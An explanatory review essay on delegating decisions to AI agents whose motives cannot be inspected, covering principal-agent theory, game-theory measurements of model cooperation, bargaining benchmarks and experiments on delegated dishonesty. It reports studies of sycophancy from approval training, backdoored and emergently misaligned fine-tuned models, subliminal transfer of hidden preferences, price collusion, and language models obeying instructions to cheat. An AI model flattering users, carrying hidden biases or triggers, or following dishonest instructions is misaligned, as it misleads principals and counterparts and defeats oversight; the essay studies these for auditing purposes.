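# Delegating decisions to AI agents whose motives cannot be inspected, and how to audit them for social influence

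## What it means to delegate to an agent you cannot inspect

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps, and carries them out through other software, with actions such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It includes only systems that make consequential decisions with little oversight, plan towards a broad goal, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited in the index, 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

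Stephen Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) describes an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. Here the agent is an AI and the *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *counterpart* is a person other than the principal whom the agent affects, such as a seller, a job applicant or a fellow member of a group.

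Definitions of delegation to AI vary in breadth. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some basis for trust. Neither definition quite fits a manager who asks a chatbot which supplier to use and then follows its suggestion. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) covers such cases by defining delegation as taking an AI recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than the person would otherwise have given it. Under this definition, asking for background information need not count as delegation, but acting on the answer may. A broad definition includes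 both letting an agent make or carry out a decision and adopting its recommendation with little independent checking. It is uncertain how common the second kind is because, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge, most studies so far measure intentions and self-reported use, not observed reliance.

### From language model to agent

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights by *training*, in which an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as sample conversations or answers that people have rated. It turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. Developers can reward even-handedness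 in fine-tuning, but this does not write a rule about suppliers into the weights that they could later read.

A company builds the rest of the agent around the model. The *system prompt* is standing text the company puts before every task, usually hidden from the user. *Tools* are programs the model can call, such as a catalogue search or a payment service. *Memory* is text stored from earlier work. Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe the typical agent in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* as a language model joined to tools, memory and a planning loop.

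Suppose a manufacturer tells a purchasing agent to reorder bearings when stock is low. The surrounding program joins the system prompt, the instruction and any relevant memory into one text and passes it to the model. The model produces a request in an agreed format, for example to search a catalogue. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes the full text back to the model. This loop repeats for a few rounds until the model produces an order, which the program places.

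Suppose two suppliers, A and B, offer the same part at the same price, with the same delivery date and equally good records, and the manufacturer has no other reason to prefer either. Over many such orders, the agent picks supplier A 52% of the time, an invented figure deliberately close to even. Identical requests can end in different orders because the program usually draws each next word at random, according to the model's probabilities. "Picks" here describes the program's output and doesn't imply intention.

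### What can stay out of view

The counterpart may not know that an AI is acting. The sales clerk at supplier B sees only an email or an order form. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. Six of the agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, so their visits resemble human traffic. Missing documentation is weaker evidence than observed concealment, and the index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents' behaviour.

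Even the agent's developer may not know why it acted as it did. Anyone with the weights can read their values, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that those values jointly implement computations that are hard to reverse-engineer. If asked, the agent will give a reason, perhaps that A had the better delivery record. The model generates that reason as more text, and it may not match the process that produced the order.

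The principal may not know who shaped the agent. Cheong and colleagues identify four contributors: a model trainer, a host that runs the model and sets policies for its use, a developer who builds the surrounding software, and the user. A preference for supplier A could enter through any of their contributions. A's name may be more common in the training text, the system prompt may mention preferred partners, the catalogue tool may list A first, or the memory may contain a note of last month's order. The manufacturer sees little beyond its own instruction. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, which businesses use to assemble agents from templates, the platform selects the underlying model automatically and the business sets the task. As Staufer and colleagues observe, neither can fully see what the other contributed.

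*Opaque delegation* generally means delegating to an agent whose reasons nobody can inspect. Some experimenters use the phrase more narrowly, for delegation that the counterpart cannot see. An agent's reasons can stay hidden even when the counterpart knows about the delegation. For example, if the agent identifies itself as an AI in every email, supplier B still cannot find out why it lost the order.

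What an investigator can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With *black-box access*, they can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, they can also read and change its weights and the internal activity those weights produce as the model runs. Most of the indexed agents depend on closed models from a few companies, so the businesses that deploy them have black-box access at best, and supplier B may not have even that. White-box access allows methods that are impossible with black-box access, but it does not by itself make a model understandable, because an investigator can read the numbers without knowing what they mean.

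### A lean that no single order reveals

Most product testing measures *capability*, which is whether a model can do something. The purchasing agent can compare two quotes, stay within budget and order the right part, and each of its orders is correct. Its lean towards A is a matter of *propensity*, which is how often a model does something unprompted. A *social tendency* is a regular lean in how an agent treats or steers people, such as cooperating, flattering or favouring a party. The tendency is *hidden* if nobody told the principal about it and the agent does not report it when asked.

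A single order is very weak evidence of a lean. Suppose a manager thinks the agent is equally likely to be even-handed, choosing A 50% of the time, or to lean towards A, choosing it 52% of the time. If one order goes to A, the probability of a lean rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.50), or 51.0%; if it goes to B, the probability falls to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.50), or 49.0%. Reading the order more closely does not help, because an even-handed agent would have produced the same order half the time. The lean shows up only as a pattern across many orders, and even a hundred are far too few to establish it.

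### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a well-developed theory of principals who know less than their agents. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the difficulties into two types. In *hidden action*, also called moral hazard, the agent does something the principal cannot watch, and the result depends partly on that action and partly on chance. A patient cannot check how diligent a physician was, or infer it from a poor recovery, which may be due to chance. In *hidden information*, also called adverse selection, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent did and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do. Life insurers face this when applicants know more about their own health than the company does.

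Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that hidden information and hidden action are both problems with AI agents, because a user has limited knowledge of an agent before delegating and may struggle to judge how well it did afterwards. The purchasing agent's lean is mainly a problem of hidden information. The manufacturer sees every order but does not know what sort of agent placed it. Hidden action covers the steps before the order, such as which catalogue pages the agent opened and which quotes it dropped.

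The manufacturer is worse off than the principals in Arrow's examples in two respects. First, a patient's recovery is at least some evidence of the physician's effort, but A's and B's bearings work equally well, so no result could reveal a lean toward one supplier. Second, an insurance applicant knows the health information that the insurer lacks, but quite possibly nobody knows whether a language model has such a lean.

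Some of the remedies people have long used for these problems with human agents work better than others when applied to AI agents. A firm hiring a purchasing officer, for example, starts with interviews and perhaps a trial task. This screening may work even better on a model, which, unlike a human candidate, can be tested on ten thousand variants of the same purchase with no memory of the earlier ones. But it is unclear how reliable the results are, since an agent's account of itself and its behavior in an obvious test may differ from its behavior at work.

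Whether an incentive works depends on what the agent wants. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a miner whose employer cannot observe effort. A find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a failure $500. Hard work leads to a find with probability 2/3, and shirking with probability 1/3. On a fixed wage, which this simplified example sets at zero, the miner shirks and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for a find, makes hard work worthwhile to the miner. The employer then expects 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

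The bonus works because the miner wants money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money", and notes that giving an agent an interest in its own resources would create the conflict that incentives are supposed to fix. Training resembles pay in that it reinforces some outputs over others, but the developer controls it, not the manufacturer. Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about economic tools because they think recent experiments show that models can acquire goals nobody gave them. That might justify incentives for an agent with something like a goal at stake. But an agent can have a 52% lean without having a goal, and it is hard to see how a bonus would affect that lean.

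Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster than people can read. Of the 30 indexed agents, ten provide detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they hit a limit. A good trace would help with hidden action by showing which quotes the purchasing agent dropped, but it would not show why the agent dropped them.

The remaining safeguards are reputation and liability. Arrow observed that professional conduct also rests on ethics absorbed during education, on formal punishment and on reputation. A corrupt purchasing officer can lose their job, their reputation and perhaps their liberty. An AI agent has no income, reputation or liberty to lose, as Cheong and colleagues stress, so the threat of losing them does not deter it. Penalties can still deter the companies behind the agent, but divided authorship makes it harder to establish which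 company was at fault. If supplier B complains, the model's developer can blame the system prompt, the software company can blame the model, and both can blame the manufacturer's instruction. Cheong and colleagues argue that without records of who set what, an outsider can hardly distinguish carelessness from a known risk or a deliberate trade-off. Whom the law would hold responsible is a separate question. Reputation is also a weak safeguard here because a company's reputation suffers only if people notice the misconduct.

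### One model, thousands of buyers

The two suppliers are equally good, so the manufacturer loses nothing if the agent favors one and has little reason to check whether it does. Supplier B does have a reason to check, but it lacks the access to do so.

If 5,000 firms use agents that run on the same model, and each firm makes 200 of these toss-up purchases a year, A receives about 520,000 of the million orders and B about 480,000, even though the suppliers are equally good. The gap is this large because copies of a model all lean the same way. If 5,000 human buyers instead made the purchases, each with the same two-point lean but towards A or B at random, their leans would largely cancel, and A would usually finish within about a thousand orders of 500,000.

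If much of a population relies on the same or similar systems, people's decisions become correlated in ways that do not reflect what they want. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this general danger behavioural homogenisation. They connect it with *algorithmic monoculture*, Kleinberg and Raghavan's term for many decision-makers using one algorithm, which can leave society worse off even when the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. They do not think homogenisation is inevitable, since it depends on how few providers there are, how similar their models' outputs are, how much prompts and personalisation vary, and how closely people follow the advice.

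The evidence on the number of providers is fairly clear. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the indexed agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, although nine let users choose among providers. The variety of prompts is harder to judge. The gap of 40,000 orders depends on every firm's agent keeping the same lean, but different system prompts, catalogues and memories could weaken that lean in one firm and reverse it in another. Staufer and colleagues note that reliance on a few model families makes an auditor's work easier because there are only a handful of models to examine.

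## Which social tendencies AI agents show, and where they come from

A purchasing agent's preference for one supplier is easy to measure by counting the orders each supplier gets. Selfishness, trust and fairness are harder to measure in ordinary work, because an outsider can rarely tell a selfish bargainer from one with a small budget. Economists therefore use games, artificial situations in which the experimenter sets the payoff of each choice, so that a player's choices show how it weighs its own gain against someone else's.

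### How a game turns a tendency into a number

The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave language models a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

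Affonso's prompt states that the players will meet for ten rounds. Against an opponent who plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because the opponent has no round left in which to retaliate. But if both players expect defection in round ten, cooperating in round nine can't secure later cooperation, so defecting is better there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Economists call this *backward induction*. In the experiments Affonso cites, however, 10 to 20% of people still cooperate in the last round.

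A model's score is the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to get from such scores to preferences. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions adapted from an experiment with 112 people. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, and the people 30%. GPT-4o did not attribute the same generosity to others, since it put the chance of another first mover cooperating at only 53%. Lu and colleagues then fitted a formula for how much an agent values an outcome:

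value = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player behaved identically − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far the agent is ahead)

Here α measures envy, β measures guilt, and κ measures the weight on acting as one would want everyone to act. The best-fitting β was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for the people. With Affonso's payoffs, and leaving α and κ aside, an agent values defecting against a cooperator at 5 − 5β. This is 1.95 for GPT-4o's β, which is worse than the 3 points from cooperating, and 3.8 for the people's, which is better. Lu and colleagues offer these parameters as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that GPT-4o computes anything like guilt.

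### Cooperation across 25 models

Affonso ran 51,906 trials with 25 models from seven developers. The 38 games included dilemmas, auctions, bargaining and tests of trust. Each prompt gave the rules in words, the history of play and a choice between arbitrary letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the models' choices.

The models behave similarly in games that reward skill. Affonso measures their disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.06 for coordination (how often players match each other's choices) and 0.11 for strategic depth. The models differ much more in their cooperation rates, which, averaged over ten cooperation games, ran from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but the comparison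 is imperfect because the models played ten rounds and could remember earlier play.

The average conceals quite different ways of playing, as these figures from Affonso show (all in per cent):

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
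| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Most of the models reciprocate. Opus 4.6 almost always cooperates after its opponent cooperates and rarely does after its opponent defects, while GPT-5 Nano defects whatever the opponent does. Unusually, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so an opponent could benefit by defecting against it.

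Because reciprocating models copy their opponents, their scores depend on whom they meet, and Affonso's models did not all meet the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each. The round counts in Affonso's data allow a rough correction. Opponents of Opus 4.6 had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and opponents of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%. If Haiku 4.5 had met opponents as cooperative as those of Opus 4.6, its cooperation from the second round on would have risen by this estimate from about 37% to about 51%, compared with 68% for Opus 4.6. A little under half of the gap between the two may therefore come from the experiment's design. The same correction would barely raise the cooperation rate of GPT-5 Nano, which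 cooperates about 2% of the time even with an opponent that has just cooperated.

A buyer who knows only which company developed a model could badly misjudge how cooperative it is. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, and the cooperation rates of the four larger Claude models do fall within 2.5 points of one another. But the rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Those ranges are wider than the differences between the company averages, which are 55% for Anthropic, 32% for Google and 28% for OpenAI.

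The scores also change from one generation to the next, in opposite directions at different companies. OpenAI's small "Mini" models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). Neither trend holds for all of a company's models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 scored 48.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. A firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 1.9 times as often (93.7%, up from 49.7%). Affonso's warning that it would defect 33 times as often is wrong, but the increase is still large for a routine upgrade, and it affects how long an audit stays valid.

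Affonso sorts the models into three types by how they play the last round. The first type, which includes Opus 4.6, usually still cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro, an example of the second, cooperates in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. The third type, which includes GPT-5 Nano, defects from the start. Affonso interprets cooperation as an end in itself for the first type and a means to a good reputation for the second. The evidence for the second interpretation is fairly good, because cooperation drops suddenly, exactly when retaliation becomes impossible. The first interpretation is less certain, because a model that only copied its opponent's previous move would also cooperate in the last round if the opponent had just done so. Affonso also accepts that these models may not apply backward induction. In a long business relationship, the difference would matter to the other party mainly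 at the end of the contract.

### Bargaining on a user's behalf

*SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark from Microsoft Research, tests agents on two tasks that people do delegate, arranging a meeting and buying a product, rather than on games like the prisoner's dilemma. In the first task, the agent knows how much its user likes each time slot, and the other side's preferences are exactly opposite. In the second, the agent knows the highest price its user will pay, and the seller has a private minimum price. The other side always opens with a proposal that is bad for the user, and the two have at most ten rounds to agree. Gemini 3 Flash always plays the other side.

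The main score is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. Suppose the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, leaving $40 to bargain over. A deal at $70 scores (100 − 70) / 40 = 0.75, and a deal at $98 scores 0.05. A second score measures diligence as the share of steps at which the agent follows a fixed "reasonable agent" rule, such as checking the calendar before answering or proposing the user's favourite slot first. It is meant to catch an agent that accepts the first offer and gets a good deal by luck.

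The four models that Microsoft Research tested closed nearly every deal, but in the marketplace tasks they did so at or near the worst possible price for the user, with outcome scores clustered around zero. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on both diligence and outcome in 95% of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently but still got poor outcomes in roughly 90%. The models did better in the calendar tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90% of tasks and GPT-4.1 did so in 63%, although the average outcome was still below the midpoint.

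Such results could reflect a tendency to give way or a lack of skill. Microsoft Research tried to separate the two by adding instructions to consult every source and press for the user's best outcome. These raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on calendar tasks and 0.12 on marketplace tasks, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.4 evidently could have done better without the instructions, so part of its shortfall came from tendency, and the rest may come from lack of skill. A user would have trouble noticing either one, because the meeting still gets scheduled and the goods still arrive.

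In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time without looking at alternatives. Such an agent would favour whichever supplier answered fastest, even if nothing in the model distinguished that supplier from the others. The choice of model can also matter. Affonso cites a study of shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues in which one fitness tracker made up 45% of purchases under Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% under GPT-5.1.

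### How far wording and format move the scores

A game score may reflect the prompt as much as the model, and a good deal of evidence supports this. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares prompts that present identical payoffs as a business matter or as sharing between friends, and estimates that the friendly version raises cooperation by 31 percentage points across three models and four games. The estimate comes from reconstructed published rates, not new runs, but direct experiments also show that wording matters. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt gives the model a score for how similar the other player is. Models cooperated less when the prompt gave the same information as a degree of difference, such as 20% different instead of 80% similar.

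Asking an AI agent about emotion before it decides can change its decision. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four models and more than a thousand people watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could give up some of its own points to wipe out an unfair divider's earnings. People were more likely to punish when asked for an emotion rating before deciding, and the increase was larger in three of the four models. The models' punishment was also almost all or nothing. It jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split and then stayed high, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing required them to give up more points.

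Findings conflict on whether stakes affect how agents play. Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 without changing GPT-4o's play, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that payoff size shifts cooperation across five models. It also finds an effect of the prompt's language, but the templates differ in wording too, so the two are hard to separate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a group game often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. That comparison used older models and only six to ten runs of each.

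Some patterns persist despite these changes. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), players take turns choosing whether to take, which ends the game, or pass. The choice of model affected the outcome more than the type of prompt or the rule for dividing what was left at the end. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* likewise found that cooperation changed little when the payoff numbers changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open models cooperated more than people do, even when the options were called blue and yellow. So the ranking of models within one set-up probably reflects something about the models, but the scores themselves transfer less well to other set-ups. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports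 that every model it tested either cooperated far more than the human range of 20 to 50% or never cooperated, yet 12 of Affonso's 25 models fall inside that range.

A broad label such as "selfish" is less reliable across experiments. When Lu and colleagues gave their games to o3-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, it behaved almost exactly like a self-interested player. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the odds of o3-mini paying to punish unfairness were nearly 12 times those of a person, and a self-interested player would never pay for that in a one-off anonymous game. DeepSeek-R1 also behaved differently across experiments. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated 225 residents choosing among nine districts, where moving to a slightly crowded district could benefit the mover but lower everyone's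 combined satisfaction. DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the common good first. In Affonso's games it cooperated 36.6% of the time, which ranked in the middle of the models tested. Li and colleagues had told their agents to consider total satisfaction as well as their own, which may account for some of the difference.

There is also little sign yet that behaviour in games predicts conduct in delegated work. All four models in Microsoft Research's benchmark also appear in Affonso's data, where their cooperation ranges from 48.4% for GPT-5.4 to 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The marketplace shows no visible difference to match, since all four gave away nearly everything there. This is a weak test, because it covers only four models at differing settings and their marketplace scores are bunched at zero, which leaves little variation to predict. A stronger method would measure how well behaviour under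 some descriptions of a game predicts behaviour under a new one. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up this test with 40 retellings of each game. It trains a statistical model on some retellings, then compares its predictions for a held-out retelling with those of a model trained on that retelling.

Affonso's newest models date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol by offering it a trade in which it would be discontinued and the other player would gain 10,000 credits. In most conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted sometimes, but less than half the time. It accepted at high rates when the prompt described the other player as having different weights and similar capabilities. The paper concludes that the model cooperates out of both concern for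 others and calculation of advantage. A single cooperation rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would hide how much depends on the description of the other party, which an agent's user may never see.

### Where the tendencies come from

Affonso suggests that models share strategic skill because they learn from much the same text, and differ in how much they cooperate because each company then trains them differently. The data are observational, so they cannot establish the cause. Lu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, between three models from OpenAI. Under prompts that led GPT-4o to cooperate nearly always, o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI optimised for science and coding, hardly ever cooperated. OpenAI may not have intended either result.

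**Training on approval.** Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the assistant's weights towards answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters choose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than its accuracy warrants, agreement is rewarded slightly more, and thousands of adjustments push the assistant towards agreeing. Lu and colleagues think general training for helpfulness and harmlessness may also explain why GPT-4o put others first even in imagined life-and-death choices.

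When a model learns to flatter users, its approval ratings rise, just as they do when training succeeds. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for flattery. This extreme case came to light quickly because millions of people used the model, but a milder one might have been mistaken for ordinary popularity.

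Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behavior in others. In a January 2026 paper in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. This did not happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for teaching. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's attitude to the user, as well as on the code itself.

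A developer who checked the code such a model wrote would find the flaws, but would have no obvious reason to ask it about anything else. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A developer who did ask unrelated questions, but without the trigger, could still miss the problem.

**Data written by other models.** Developers often train one model on another's output because it is cheaper than paying people to write. If the first model recommends supplier A too often, the second can learn the same bias from the examples, and a developer might catch it by counting the recommendations. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can also pass on a preference through data that has no obvious connection to it. Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered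 out everything else, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The same method could also pass on misaligned behaviour. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, but the risk remains for a company that trains its models on output from others built on the same base. Someone inspecting the training file would see only numbers, so a record of which model wrote them would be more useful.

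A developer or deployer can also **plant a tendency deliberately**. Lu and colleagues did this by writing only 400 examples for each of two agents. Each example was a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, followed by step-by-step reasoning to the best choice. For the "rational" agent, the best choice maximised its own expected payoff. For the "moral" agent, the best choice maximised an equally weighted combination of that payoff and what the agent would get if the other player behaved identically (κ = 0.5 in the formula above). Lu and colleagues uploaded the examples to OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service and never had access to the weights, so a business that rents a model could do the same.

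The training worked, though not exactly as designed. After the other player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time, the moral agent 89% and the rational agent never. But the rational agent always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own stated expectations made this a losing choice. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because the examples they selected included many payoffs for which cooperating first was the best move. The rational agent also returned money in 55% of cases in a trust game, where a purely self-interested player would keep everything. Developers who deliberately train a tendency into an agent may therefore not know exactly what tendency they have produced.

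The change also carried over to tasks that were not in the 400 examples. Lu and colleagues had each agent set prices as one of two competing sellers. They compared its price with the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational agent charged the competitive price, the moral agent charged much less, and the original GPT-4o charged somewhat more. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the competitive price, and GPT-4o came close to what a monopolist would charge.

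Standard safety checks would not have exposed any of this. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved results on tests of social bias, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and needless refusal, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. A company that ran only those tests would have concluded that the model had improved and missed its new attitude to money. OpenAI, which hosted the training, would have received a file of puzzles that looked harmless.

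A deployer can try the same thing more easily through the system prompt. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates whether it was described as self-interested or moral, so broad descriptions of character seem to be a poor tool. A specific instruction, such as to prefer supplier A when quotes are equal, requires much less of the model and would probably work better. The model's developer might find no trace of this instruction in the weights, because it is only in the prompt.

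## How delegated agents change what people do and believe

A model's tendency, whether from training or a system prompt, has social consequences only if it changes what someone does or thinks. Delegation itself can change how people behave. They may ask an agent to do things they would not do themselves, and the people the agent deals with may treat it less generously than they would treat a person. An agent that talks to people can also shift their opinions or the conventions a group settles on.

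Few experiments have had people formally hand over decisions to AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved this kind of delegation.

### What people ask an agent to do

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

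In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The way they instructed the program made a large difference to how many stayed honest:

| Who reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
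| A program learning from examples | Which of three data sets it learned from: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Where to set a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest each way of delegating makes people feel. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program and still think of themselves as honest, whereas someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same.

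The figure of 15% may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it without much thought would count as honest one time in seven, or 14%. The pattern held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls, but a middling setting inflates the reports too, so this measure doesn't rule out careless choices. The comparison between reporting in person and writing rules avoids the problem, because both require an exact number for each roll. Honesty was still about 20 points lower among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. They had also expected more people to delegate when the interface was vague, but about half did so with every interface. The excuse that a vague interface offers apparently didn't lead more people to delegate, though many used it when they had it.

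Most current agents take instructions in ordinary language, and people behaved better when they delegated to agents this way. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate for written rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans.

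The agents' obedience differed far more. Another 975 participants acted as human agents and earned money for following their instructions. Across this study and a similar one on tax, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Language models obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models also obeyed cheating instructions that people had written for human agents, so the wording does not explain the difference.

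In the tax study, participants declared income they had just earned, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Here principals did intend machine agents to underreport slightly more than human agents, declaring 82.9% of the income rather than 85.0%.

The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Later models may refuse more often, but the results give no strong reason to assume so, since GPT-4, the oldest, was the easiest to restrain. In the die task, the other three still cheated in most cases when the prompt included a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, was the only warning that stopped most of the cheating in all four models. Developers cannot write such a specific ban in advance for every task.

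### When delegation makes people more generous

Delegation does not always bring out worse behaviour. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis compared decisions made in person and through an agent in four games, in a preregistered programme designed for 3,200 participants. Their research centre, RC Trust (2026), reports that people chose more generously through an agent in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. They cooperated less through an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, cooperating gives the best result, but only if the other player cooperates too. In the snowdrift game, each player would rather the other did the work, but would do it alone rather than leave it undone.

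Participants kept full control of the agent by writing its rules or prompt, setting its goal, or choosing its training data. They were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more. These are first results, and RC Trust reports only the direction of each effect, so the effects could be large or trivial.

One possible explanation is that one person decides the outcome of a dictator game, while in the other three games players also have to guess what the other side will do. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon (2022) found in an earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, that participants wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less to a common effort. If participants in the newer study expected to play with other people's agents and had similarly low expectations of them, they would have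 had a reason to cooperate less in those three games but not in the dictator game.

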